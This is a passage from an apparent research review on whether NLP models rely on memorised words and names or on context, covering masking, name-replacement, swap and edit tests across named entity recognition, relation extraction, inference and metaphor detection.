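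Word-only BERT beats context-only BERT by much more on CoNLL than on MUC-6. Agarwal and colleagues also attribute this to the overlap, but their own figures do not fit that explanation, because the overlap on MUC-6 is almost as high, at 64%, and the word-only scores are similar. The context-only scores differ more, and the writing style of the two corpora may explain part of that difference. In the MUC-6 test set, a title such as "Mr" precedes 35% of people's names, compared with under 3% in CoNLL. A model can label any name after "Mr" correctly without having seen it before.

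A model can use context and still generalise poorly to other kinds of text. About 32% of the organisations in CoNLL's test set occur in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1", where country names stand for teams. A model that labels *France* an organisation here has used the context to override the word's usual label. But it may have learned only the layout of a sports result, which doesn't help with the Wikipedia or MUC-6 texts, where the researchers found no sports results like these. *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models* (2020) similarly found that performance depends on whether the training data contained the name's context, as well as the name.

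Average scores hide these differences, so other researchers have built tests around unfamiliar or misleading names. Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, tested models separately on terms they could have memorised, new synonyms of known concepts, and new concepts. The best models had trouble with both kinds of new term. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021) collected Wikipedia sentences in which the context contradicts the type that a name suggests. In one, *Gonzales* is clearly a city, but leading models labelled it a person. Such sentences are better than ordinary ones for testing whether a model uses context or memorised names, because the two lead to different answers.

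### Sentences that do not reveal the type

A model with a low context-only score may be bad at using context, or the context may not contain the answer. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues gave people sentences with a word hidden. They chose 200 cases from CoNLL that an LSTM, a recurrent network they had trained to label each word using only the words around it, had got wrong. The LSTM had an F1 of 59.8 on CoNLL, higher than BERT's 51.6, perhaps because it had learned to label words without seeing them.

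Three annotators judged each case, and most of them chose the correct answer in 47 of the 200 (23.5%). For example, they recognised a missing country in a list of South-East Asian states. In 55.5% of cases most of them agreed on a wrong answer, and in the remaining 21% they had no majority, so most of the network's errors came from sentences that people could not label correctly either. One such sentence, with *Italy* hidden, described Alessandra Mussolini as the granddaughter of a country's dictator, and the annotators thought the missing word was a person. Their guess was sensible, like many of the human errors on word meaning.

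People did better on the same 200 cases when they saw only the word, getting 132 right (66%). This is partly because the researchers had selected sentences in which context had already failed. Some of the remaining errors involved the dataset's own conventions. For example, people called *Philadelphia* a place, but in CoNLL it is often a sports team and so an organisation.

Models can sometimes use context that people cannot. With the word hidden, BERT was right in about half of the 153 cases where people had failed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that it had seen similar contexts in training. In another of their examples, the hidden word was *Celta*, followed by *Vigo* and a row of numbers. The annotators did not recognise a name, but a model trained on hundreds of sports reports could learn that such a row belongs to a football club.

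### Choosing between two partial models

If the word-only model is right about some names and the context-only model about others, combining them better might improve the results. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the possible gain with an oracle, which uses the correct answers to pick whichever model is right for each word. No real system can do this, but the oracle's score is a rough upper limit for any method that chooses between the two models.

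| Test set | Full BERT | Oracle: word-only or context-only | Oracle: either of these or full BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | 92.5 | 92.5 | 96.5 |
| Wikipedia | 75.2 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| MUC-6 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 98.5 |

On MUC-6, full BERT beats the first oracle, so it must correctly label some words that neither partial model can, by using the name and the context together. On Wikipedia, the oracle beats full BERT by 11.6 points. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that systems could combine the word and its context better, and suggest that BERT relies so heavily on the word that useful context has little effect.

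Some of the oracle's lead is luck, however. If two people each guess a coin toss at random, at least one is right 75% of the time. The oracle also removes every false alarm that only one model raises. This matters most for the largest gain in the study, from combining context-only BERT with the context-only recurrent network. Their F1 scores on CoNLL were 51.6 and 59.8, and the oracle reached 83.7. BERT had mistaken thousands of ordinary words for names, and the oracle corrected each of these errors unless the network also made an error on the same word.

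### Replacing names with their types

Relation extraction allows a finer comparison, because experimenters can hide a name but still reveal what kind of thing it refers to. In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on TACRED, a dataset of 106,264 sentences with 42 labels, one of which means "no relation". They used five versions of the input, each illustrated in the table with a sentence about SpaceX.

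| Input | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk | 0.683 |
| Names replaced by types | ORGANISATION was founded by PERSON | 0.686 |
| Context only | SUBJECT was founded by OBJECT | 0.570 |
| Names only | SpaceX, Elon Musk | 0.466 |
| Types only | ORGANISATION, PERSON | 0.277 |

A name indicates what kind of thing it refers to, which limits the possible relations. A person and a date may be linked by a birth, for example, but one cannot be a subsidiary of the other. The type version keeps this information but removes the name, and it reversed the whole fall from 0.683 to 0.570. On average, then, BERT gained nothing from knowing which organisation or person the sentence was about. Without the type version, the fall could be mistaken for the loss of memories about particular companies and people.

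Names alone still scored 19 points higher than types alone, so they contain other useful information, such as pairs that recur in the data or facts that BERT learned in pretraining. Most of this information seems to be redundant in a full sentence.

Models with equal average scores can also differ on individual examples, with gains and losses that cancel out. The type model shared 95.7% of the full model's correct answers but only 68.1% of its errors. Some of the full model's errors look like lexical memorisation. In the training data, *Washington* appeared only with the label for a person's state of residence, and the model gave that label to a sentence about someone born there. The type model did not recognise *Ruben* and *Ruben van Assouw* as the same boy, because it could not compare the spellings.

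Peng and colleagues also examined a sample of the errors that BERT made only when the names were hidden. In 42% of them, the sentence stated the relation clearly. In 31%, the sentence contained no recognisable clue, and in 27% it was ambiguous, for instance between a city and a country. As with entity recognition, more than half of the errors involved sentences that did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

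Whether BERT does better with names or with context depends on the amount of training data. With 1% of the TACRED training data, or about 680 sentences, BERT scored 0.220 from names alone and 0.167 from context alone. With 10%, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.433 and 0.446. Training on all the data raised the context-only score by another 0.12 and the names-only score by 0.03. BERT seems to learn the shortcut of relying on names first and the many ways of expressing a relation later.

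How much a model relies on names or context also depends on the dataset. On ChemProt, a set of biomedical texts, BERT scored 0.792 with the full input, 0.777 with context only and 0.463 with names only. On Wiki80, which draws on Wikipedia and its database of facts, the three scores were 0.913, 0.810 and 0.781.

### Replacing names with other names

Later studies with stronger models did not reproduce the result that types can fully replace names. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) report that on TACRED, a model called IRE had an F1 of 74.6 with names and 60.9 with types. LUKE, a model pretrained to represent entities as well as words, fell from 72.7 to 44.9. In *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) found a smaller drop for LUKE, from 71.1 to 63.6.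 Stronger models may have learned more about particular names, but LUKE's drop differs so much between the two studies that the details of the replacement must also matter. The drops are therefore poor measures of how much a model uses names.

Both studies also replaced names at test time with others of the same type, so the input still looked like a normal sentence. A model that has learned the relation from the context should give the same answer. TACRED makes memorising easy because its 15,509 test sentences have only 420 different names as subjects, and *ShopperTrak* alone is the subject of 270 of them.

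When Wang and colleagues replaced names with new ones from a list of over 900,000 people and organisations, LUKE's F1 fell from 72.7 to 45.0. However, whenever the model answered correctly, their procedure inserted new names and tried again, up to 200 times. A model that makes a mistake with one in every 100 new names would fail at least once in 200 independent attempts on about 87% of the sentences (our calculation). The result shows that names can change LUKE's answers, but it greatly overstates how often an ordinary new name would do so.

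Mensah and colleagues adapted the method and found smaller drops. They also included models trained with masked names, which provide a useful comparison.

| Model | F1 with original names | F1 with new names |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 70.8 | 61.5 |
| RoBERTa-Large, names masked | 62.0 | 60.6 |
| LUKE-Large | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| LUKE-Large, names masked | 63.6 | 61.7 |

The ordinary models scored 7 to 9 points higher than the masked ones with the original names, but only about 1 or 2 points higher with new names. Seeing a name therefore helped much less when the name was unfamiliar. This fits lexical memorisation, although the new names may also have been rarer or less natural in their sentences. Replacing names in the same way lowered RoBERTa-Large's score by 9.8 points on a biomedical dataset but only 2.4 on a financial one.

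### Rare names in a Sanskrit epic

In *Padārtha*, Sarkar, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a much less familiar kind of text. Their benchmark labels 108,335 mentions of names in the *Mahābhārata*, an ancient Sanskrit epic, using five broad categories or 18 fine ones. They chose 5,000 test verses to include rare names, and about half of the test mentions have a form that is not in the training data.

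The table gives recall (the percentage of names that a model found and labelled correctly) for the broad categories. The last column shows the percentages that the model labelled correctly, labelled wrongly and missed among 1,227 mentions whose correct fine category is not the most common one for that form. MuRIL is an encoder pretrained on Indian languages. The prompted models received instructions and five labelled examples, but no fine-tuning.

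| Model | Seen names | Unseen names | Less common label: right, wrong, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 24.0 | 24.2, 32.6, 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 25.1 | 31.8, 32.1, 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 30.4 | 17.8 | 4.8, 6.7, 88.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B, fine-tuned | 77.0 | 27.2 | 25.3, 27.4, 47.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B, prompted | 59.3 | 26.5 | 17.7, 28.9, 53.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 86.3 | 67.2 | 59.5, 27.1, 13.3 |

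The fine-tuned models found and correctly labelled about 80% of the seen names but only about 25% of the unseen ones. Part of this gap arises because unseen names are rarer and therefore harder. Prompted Gemma, which never trained on the labelled verses, still has a gap of 33 points. Compared with prompting, fine-tuning raised Gemma's recall by 17.7 points on seen names and by 0.7 on unseen ones, so nearly all the benefit went to names in the training data. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted version finds and labels names in two separate steps, and its five examples may include the name in question.

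The true gap for new names could be even larger. Sarkar and colleagues count a name as seen only if its exact form appears in the training data. Sanskrit names have many inflected forms, so some of the "unseen" names are probably new forms of familiar ones.

They conclude that fine-tuned models fall back on a name's most common label. The last column is consistent with this, since those models were wrong at least as often as they were right, but it does not show which of the 17 possible wrong labels they chose. Prompted Gemma also did worse than fine-tuned Gemma on these mentions, so fine-tuning did not create the problem. Counting how many wrong answers matched the name's most common label would be a more direct test.

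Sarkar and colleagues also trained one MuRIL classifier on names alone and another on verses with the name masked. They measured how many bits of information the name and the context each provided about the category. If the correct category makes up a quarter of the training data and the classifier gives it a probability of one half, the gain is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. With the fine categories, the context provided 1.19 bits on average and the name provided −0.31.

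Names can be informative even when the value is negative, because a classifier can lose many bits on a single confident mistake. For example, it would lose 4.6 bits by giving that same category a probability of 0.01. Half the names in this test were new, so the classifier had many chances to make such mistakes. On CoNLL, most names were familiar, and the word was more informative than the context. The choice of test names can therefore reverse the ranking of word and context.

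The context was informative, but the fine-tuned models still failed on most unseen names. One reason is that the two classifiers were given the words that formed the name, while the full models had to find them. Most of the fine-tuned models' errors were names they missed entirely. All the models except one, which used a Latin transcription, received the text in Devanagari, which lacks the capital letters that make English names easy to find.

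### Changing the labels instead of the names

In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about large language models. They fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to rewrite a sentence with a label around each name. The best reached an F1 of 93.85 on CoNLL, compared with 91.70 for an ordinary BERT. CoNLL has been public for many years, so the researchers wanted to know whether the models had memorised its names and labels in pretraining.

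Zhan and colleagues first prompted the models with five examples and no fine-tuning. The scores were far lower than after fine-tuning, which suggests that the models had not memorised the answers. They then replaced the labels for person, place, organisation and other names with the letters A to D and fine-tuned the models again. Average F1 fell by 0.17 points when the instructions explained the letters and rose by 0.01 when they did not. They also ran this test on CleanCoNLL, a corrected version of CoNLL-2003 that users have to assemble themselves, so its full text is unlikely to have been in the pretraining data. F1 on CleanCoNLL fell by 0.04 points with explanations and rose by 0.02 without them. They conclude that the models recognise entities and do not rely on memorised labels.

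The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the models do not need to have seen the original label names in pretraining. A lookup table would pass the same test. If *Germany* is labelled "C" instead of "location" in the training data, the table stores "C" and scores the same on the relabelled test set. A fine-tuned model could memorise the new labels just as easily.

Zhan and colleagues' error analysis suggests that knowledge of particular words does affect the answers. CoNLL puts adjectives derived from place names in the "other" category, but a fine-tuned LLaMA model labelled *Permian* as a place in "Permian cash prices". They attribute this to what the model learned about the region in pretraining. Wrong entity types made up 38% of this model's errors, compared with 29% for an older BERT-based system.

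The study did not hide any names or keep any out of fine-tuning, so it does not show how much the models rely on names they learned during fine-tuning. A simple first check would be to report recall separately for names that were in the fine-tuning data and names that were not, as was done for the Sanskrit benchmark. Swapping the test names for unfamiliar ones of the same type would then show whether the models give the same answers when only the name changes.

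## Why a sufficient cue need not be the one the model uses

A cue is sufficient if it is enough to get the answer right, and a sentence often contains two such cues. A context-only score above the floor shows that the context can support the right answer, but not that the full model relies on the context when the input also includes the target word. Word-only scores have the same limit.

Suppose every training sentence with *absorb* has an abstract object and is metaphorical, while every one with *collect* has a concrete object and is literal. A classifier trained on the verb alone scores 100%, and so does one trained on sentences with the verb hidden. These scores describe the data and would be the same whatever a model fine-tuned on the full sentences had learned. That model could use the verb's usual label or whether the object is abstract. It could also use both, relying on the object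 only when the verb has no usual label.

| Test | Verb's label | Object | Verb's label if known, otherwise object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence, exposed verbs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full sentence, held-out verbs | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Verb hidden at test time | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Exposed verb with the other kind of object | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Held-out verbs and test-time masking identify the first model but don't distinguish the second from the third, because both tests remove the remembered label and the third model then uses the object instead. The second and third models give different answers only when the verb and the object point to different labels, as in "The sponge absorbed the water" and "She collected her thoughts".

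Kurtyigit and colleagues call their verb model a "hybrid" of context and remembered labels. It was right on 83% of sentences with exposed verbs, whereas usual labels alone would be right on only 69%, which rules out the pure form of the third model. A milder version, in which only a strong usual label overrides the context, could still fit their scores.

A removal test can also miss a cue that the model uses. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts information as influential if removing it changes the model's answer. Information that supports an answer the model would have given anyway therefore does not count. For example, hiding *absorbed* in "The committee absorbed the cost" would not change the third model's answer, even though the model had used the verb.

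### When neither part alone gives the answer

Researchers have argued over the same gap in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Models trained on the hypothesis alone do surprisingly well, much as word-only classifiers do in word labelling. Many researchers took a low score from such a model as a sign that a dataset was sound.

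Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed why this does not follow. For their first variant of SNLI, a large inference dataset built on image captions, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this dataset because every hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model given both parts only has to copy the label from the premise.

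A premise-only test would catch that trick, so they designed a second variant that escapes both tests. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F). The combination determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
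| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. If the dataset contains only these nine combinations, both partial models score at chance, and a full model can score 100% by memorising the nine pairs.

Verbs and their objects can work the same way, as in the example of the lawyer who dismantled or coaxed an engine or a witness. A model trained on such data might memorise pairs, for example that *break* with *silence* is metaphorical, and neither partial test would show it. Holding out *break* would show that the model had memorised something, but not whether it had memorised the verb's usual label or particular pairs. To find out, the experimenter could remove "break the silence" from training, keep both words in other sentences, and test the model on the missing pair.

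Feng and colleagues also looked for a hidden shortcut in the original SNLI. A BERT classifier reached 88.28% accuracy with the full input and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, which they describe as solving 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one such example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise describes a boy smiling at a camera. Given the hypothesis and only the word *camera* from the premise, the model correctly answered "contradiction". The most similar training examples paired hypotheses about crying children with premises about people smiling at cameras.

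They call this an artefact because the extra noun seems useless to people. That is debatable for *camera*, since people often smile for photographs, so the noun gives some weak evidence about the scene. But the experiment shows that a model can use combinations that a hypothesis-only test cannot detect.

### Changing the context instead of hiding it

A high score on partial input also doesn't show whether a model given the full input ignores the context. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by rewriting the context by hand. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and on a related dataset, δ-NLI, in which a model decides whether an additional sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. With partial input, RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI and 65% on δ-NLI. With full input, it scored 91% and 82%, respectively.

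They then chose test examples that a partial-input RoBERTa, or a simple classifier based on words and short phrases, had labelled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain a shortcut. One of the researchers edited the context so that the right label changed, without changing anything else. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, which is set in a lush green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries the girl through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and get the edited example wrong.

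The table gives the full model's accuracy on the 300 edited SNLI examples, 50 for each change of label.

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa's average accuracy was 73%, and on 300 edited δ-NLI examples it was about 75% (our calculation). The simple classifier was right on only 16% and 24.3%, respectively, so individual words and phrases in the new contexts did not reveal the answer. RoBERTa clearly used the context in most cases.

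The model's predictions did not always match the edits. When the label changed from neutral to entailment, the model was wrong more often than right, which does not fit Srikanth and Rudinger's statement that its accuracy was consistently above 70%. Some errors may come from disputable labels. The second researcher labelled the edited examples without seeing the intended answers, and the two researchers agreed at a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for δ-NLI. We calculate that these values correspond to raw agreement of about 85% and 88%. The model's accuracy was about 12 points below the raw agreement on both datasets.

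Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input score is a reason to suspect that the full model ignores the context, but does not prove it. Their evidence covers one encoder and two closely related datasets. A wider study found that whether a model ignores the context depends on the data.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, used random swaps instead of hand editing. They took examples for which a model had predicted a relation between the two parts of the input, such as entailment or contradiction, and replaced one part with the corresponding part of another example. The two parts were now almost always unrelated, so the right answer was the dataset's default, such as "neutral" or "no answer". Their attentiveness score is the percentage of predictions that changed. They applied it to ten datasets,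 with five replacements per example.

Fine-tuned models changed 97–100% of their predictions on RTE, a small inference dataset, but only 46.9–81.8% on the larger MNLI, where they often still labelled two unrelated sentences as entailing or contradicting each other. The hypothesis alone also predicted the label much better in MNLI, where the best hypothesis-only model reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for always giving the most common label.

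However, full models were sometimes attentive even when partial-input models scored well. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, models given the question without its real passage did very well, yet the full models had attentiveness scores of 97.6–99.5%. The question-only models had an easier task than the full ones because the researchers gave them an unrelated passage with the correct answer inserted.

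In five of the six model families tested on MNLI, the larger model was more accurate on the ordinary test but less attentive, so higher accuracy did not imply greater attentiveness either. Each cell below gives accuracy, then attentiveness, in percent.

| Family | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.5, 74.6 | 86.3, 64.3 |
| RoBERTa | 86.8, 73.4 | 90.1, 69.8 |
| DeBERTa | 90.0, 78.8 | 91.3, 68.6 |
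| T5 | 85.8, 81.3 | 89.3, 71.5 |
| T5 version 1.1 | 60.9, 46.9 | 90.5, 79.4 |
| Flan-T5 | 86.1, 81.8 | 90.4, 77.1 |

Elazar and colleagues then added mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to the MNLI training data. The large T5's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy and respond very differently to a change in the context. But the new model may have learned only to recognise mismatched pairs, since the attentiveness test used the same kind of pair. Elazar and colleagues also warn that a model which only checks whether the two parts share words would do almost perfectly on this test, because random pairs share few.

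### Swap and edit tests for a verb

These experiments suggest two follow-up tests for word labelling. In a swap test, the experimenter replaces the target word with one that usually has the opposite label, while keeping the rest of the sentence and the right answer the same. A model that relies on remembered labels will tend to change its answer. In an edit test, the experimenter keeps the target word but changes the context so that the right answer changes. A model that uses the context should change its answer accordingly.

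*Follow* and *expect* make a convenient pair because, in the full training data that Kurtyigit and colleagues list, 85% of the 13 examples of *follow* are metaphorical, compared with 8% of the 53 examples of *expect*. The researchers held out *expect*, so the test needs a model fine-tuned on the full data. The table shows what a model would predict if it used only the verb's usual label, or only whether the object is abstract.

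| Sentence | Right label | From the verb's usual label | From the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard followed the visitor | literal | metaphorical | literal |
| The guard expected the visitor | literal | literal | literal |
| The guard followed the argument | metaphorical | metaphorical | metaphorical |
| The guard expected the argument | literal | literal | metaphorical |

The swap test replaces *followed* with *expected* in the first sentence, and the edit test replaces *visitor* with *argument*. The fourth sentence is needed because a model that uses only the object gets the other three right. Each shortcut gets three of the four right. To get all four, a model must either use the verb and its object together or have memorised the pairs.

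A simple count of changed answers can mislead, because any edit may upset a model. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, subtracts the effect of a matched control. One of its edits pastes the name of an absent object onto a picture, and the control pastes the name of an object that is there. For verbs, the equivalent is

reliance on usual labels = error rate with a misleading verb − error rate with a control verb,

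where the misleading verb's usual label is wrong for the sentence and the control verb's is right. *Followed* is misleading in "The guard … the visitor", and *expected* is the control. If a model mislabelled 30% of the sentences with misleading verbs and 12% of those with control verbs, the difference would be 18 points.

The two groups of verbs may still differ in difficulty. As in the crossed design, the experimenter can check this by running the same sentences through a second model fine-tuned without any of these verbs as targets. If remembered labels caused the 18-point difference, most of it should disappear in the second model. The edit test also needs a control, such as changing *visitor* to *driver*, which leaves the right label unchanged. The experimenter can then compare how often the model's answer changes when it should and when it should not.

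When a task has more than two labels, a model can depend on a cue but not choose the label it points to once the cue has moved. Xu and Gao's *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found this in language models that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step that caused the failure. In one dataset of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step, so picking the last step with reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. Models fine-tuned on this dataset scored 99.7–100%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue to the end of the log but left the error where it was.

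The fine-tuned models lost 31 to 99 points. A classifier with no information about where the reasoning stopped lost 9 points, so the added text explains little of the models' loss. At most 8.4% of the models' earlier answers moved to the final step, which the cue now indicated. Counting only the answers that followed the cue would therefore have made the cue look harmless. Similarly, in named entity recognition, a model that stops labelling a name correctly after a swap may assign a third label, so the experimenter should report both the fall in accuracy and the share of answers that follow the swap.

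People have to check several things by hand before trusting such tests:

- **The right label.** At least one annotator who does not know the intended answer should label each new sentence by the corpus's own rules. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 random swaps per dataset. In MNLI the original answer was wrong for all 50 new pairs, as intended, but in SNLI "neutral" was right for only 70%, because many captions seem to describe the same person. They dropped SNLI for this reason.
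- **Whether the sentence is natural.** "The guard expected the window" is odd, and a model may take the oddness for a metaphor.
- **Whether the pair is new.** If "follow the argument" is in the training data, the model may have memorised it.
- **What else changed.** The new verb should have the same tense and, ideally, the same number of tokens as the old one.

New sentences still need these checks when a language model writes them. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, used a language model to rewrite metaphorical sentences literally. It changed a premise about a woman who was Chanel's muse into one about a woman who worked as a model for the company. The hypothesis that she was Chanel's muse no longer followed, but the example kept its old label, so a correct answer counted as an error. Some of the "literal" versions also still contained metaphors.

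### Memorisers that seem to generalise

All these tests rely on a distinction between knowledge about a particular word and knowledge that applies to many words. A recent dispute about how language models learn verbs casts doubt on how well anyone can separate the two.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2, a small language model that predicts the next word, through its training. They compared its predictions after verbs of giving, such as *give* and *sell*, with those after verbs of motion, such as *go* and *walk*. The model began to distinguish the two classes about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish verbs within a class. For another pair of classes, it began to make both distinctions at the same time. A simple method that counted which words occurred with each verb distinguished individual verbs before it distinguished classes. Jian and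 Manning concluded that GPT-2 learns abstract classes before it learns how particular verbs are used.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, reproduced the class-first order with learners that had no classes at all. Each learner estimated a verb's next-word probabilities only from that verb's own examples, and nothing it learned about one verb affected another. One of them used the formula

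*P*(word | verb) = (count + *k*) / (*n* + *kV*),

where *count* is how often the word has followed the verb, *n* is the number of examples of the verb, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000. The constant *k* controls how cautious the learner is. Suppose that a word has followed a verb in 3 of 10 examples. With *k* = 0.01, its estimated probability is already 0.15. With *k* = 1, it is only 0.004, not far from the starting value of 0.001.

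They simulated verbs with many different patterns of shared and individual vocabulary, and used Jian and Manning's measures to see which differences appeared first.

| *k* | Class differences first | Verb differences first | Tie, or one not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |

The order therefore depends on how strongly the learner reacts to single examples. This is partly because of how the two tests work. A learner passes the test for classes if verbs are closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances are. It passes the test for individual verbs only if the average distance within a class exceeds a fixed value. A cautious learner's estimates all stay close together at first, so it passes the test for classes before the test for individual verbs.

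The simulations use artificial data, and Houghton and Kapatsinski do not claim that GPT-2 is a memoriser. They cite Kapatsinski (2026) to suggest that it may resemble their cautious learner. That paper, *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, found that training data from other contexts influence GPT-2's predictions in a given context, though less so as training continues. The resemblance is limited because the simulated memorisers cannot share information between contexts.

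Their more general objection, which does not depend on the simulations, is that knowledge of a word overlaps with knowledge of its class. *Give* differs from other verbs partly in ways it shares with *sell*, so a model that learns which words go with *give* also learns something about its class. A network that stores both in the same vectors may have no boundary between them. Similarly, in metaphor detection, training on labelled examples of *attack* may change weights that the model later uses for *bash*. Some word-only classifiers also pick up transferable word meaning, which belongs neither to one word nor to the context.

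The first objection does not undermine the held-out test. For a verb with no examples, *count* and *n* are both 0, so the formula gives every word the same probability, *k*/(*kV*) = 1/*V*. A metaphor detector built on the same principle would therefore score at chance on held-out verbs. RoBERTa scored 72% on balanced data, where chance is 50%, so it does not work this way.

Success on held-out verbs does not rule out a model that stores whole labelled sentences and gives a new sentence the label of the most similar one. This could work for new verbs without any general rule. Kurtyigit and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifier did roughly this with the model's vectors, and its F1 on held-out verbs was only slightly below the full model's. "Context use" in these tests therefore need not mean that the model has learned an abstract rule about metaphor.

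The tests can still measure behaviour despite the second objection. An experimenter can report how much accuracy falls when a verb's labels are missing from training, or how often the answer changes with the object. Neither result requires the model to store knowledge about words and knowledge about context in separate places. But the objection undermines any claim that a certain share of the model's knowledge is about words and the rest about context, because the context and word ratios compare scores on different inputs and do not measure parts inside the model.

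### Prompted models and metaphor

In most recent work on metaphor, researchers prompt large language models without fine-tuning them for the task. They have changed the input in several ways to find out what affects the models' output.

*Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* asked seven models for twenty substitutes for a word, once with its sentence and once without. In one version the models replaced a metaphorical word with literal ones, and in the other they did the reverse. A pair of lists scored 1 if they shared any word, and otherwise scored the similarity of their two closest words. Average scores ranged from about 65% to 82%, which the paper interprets as a sign of stable associations between words. But because one shared word is enough for a full score, a model could change nineteen of its twenty words in response to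 the sentence and still appear insensitive to context.

The same study tested whether models would still detect a metaphor when the sentence was made ungrammatical. In one condition, the researchers replaced the metaphorical word with a related word of another part of speech, turning "The council appealed by case stated" into "The council complainant by case stated". All seven models detected more metaphors in the altered sentences than in the originals. Detection rose from 34.7% to 43.7% for GPT-4 and from 28.7% to 46.4% for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 53.4% to 53.8% for a small Llama model.

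The paper suggests that models treat grammatical irregularity as a cue for metaphor. That would be a serious problem for swap tests, but the evidence is incomplete. Suitable replacements existed for only about 1,300 of the 2,900 sentences, so the two conditions did not use the same set. Every original sentence also contained a metaphor, and without literal sentences it is unclear whether the models became better at detecting metaphors or just more inclined to report them.

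Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri tested understanding instead of detection. They gave seven open models pairs of sentences from five datasets, with a metaphor in at least one sentence of each pair, and asked whether the first entailed the second. They repeated the test with the literal rewrites. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, the best model overall, and the average number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other.

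| Dataset | Accuracy: metaphorical, literal | Character changes: metaphorical, literal |
|---|---|---|
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5%, 88.6% | 101, 108 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2%, 80.6% | 27, 36 |
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4%, 88.6% | 6, 24 |
| FLUTE | 87.5%, 86.7% | 24, 37 |
| IMPLI | 95.0%, 87.6% | 12, 35 |

The model did worse on the literal versions of all five datasets. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute this to surface features. The creators of several datasets had made the second sentence by replacing a word or two in the first, and rewriting reduced the word overlap between the two. Accuracy fell most on Figurative-NLI and IMPLI, where overlap also fell most. FLUTE fits this explanation less well, because its overlap fell more than Fig-QA's but its accuracy hardly changed.

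The rewrites also changed several things, including sentence length and sometimes the right answer. A fairer comparison would include a control that reduced the overlap but kept the metaphor. The study gives good reason to distrust high scores on these datasets, but it does not measure how much a model relies on particular words.

Neither study can replace a hold-out test on a decoder, the type of model that now dominates the field. A prompted model has no fine-tuning data from which to remove words, and researchers rarely know which labelled examples it saw in pretraining. The sentences about the council come from a dataset derived from the VU Amsterdam corpus, which has been public for years. Researchers therefore cannot divide the test words into exposed and held-out ones. Kurtyigit and colleagues say their findings may not extend to decoders.

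An experimenter could easily adapt the test by fine-tuning a decoder on the filtered verb data and scoring it on the same exposed and held-out sentences. The main change is that the model would have to give its answer after reading the whole sentence. A decoder reads from left to right, so its vector for *absorbed* in "The committee absorbed the cost" contains no information about *the cost*.

A model's reliance on a cue may also change with the labelled examples it receives. Elazar and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy on MNLI rose from 53.7% with no examples in the prompt to 77.4% with nine, while its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. In Xu and Gao's experiment, prompted models lost at most 9 points when the misleading cue moved, compared with 31 to 99 points for the fine-tuned ones. A prompted model that uses context well may therefore stop doing so after fine-tuning on verbs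 with predictable labels.
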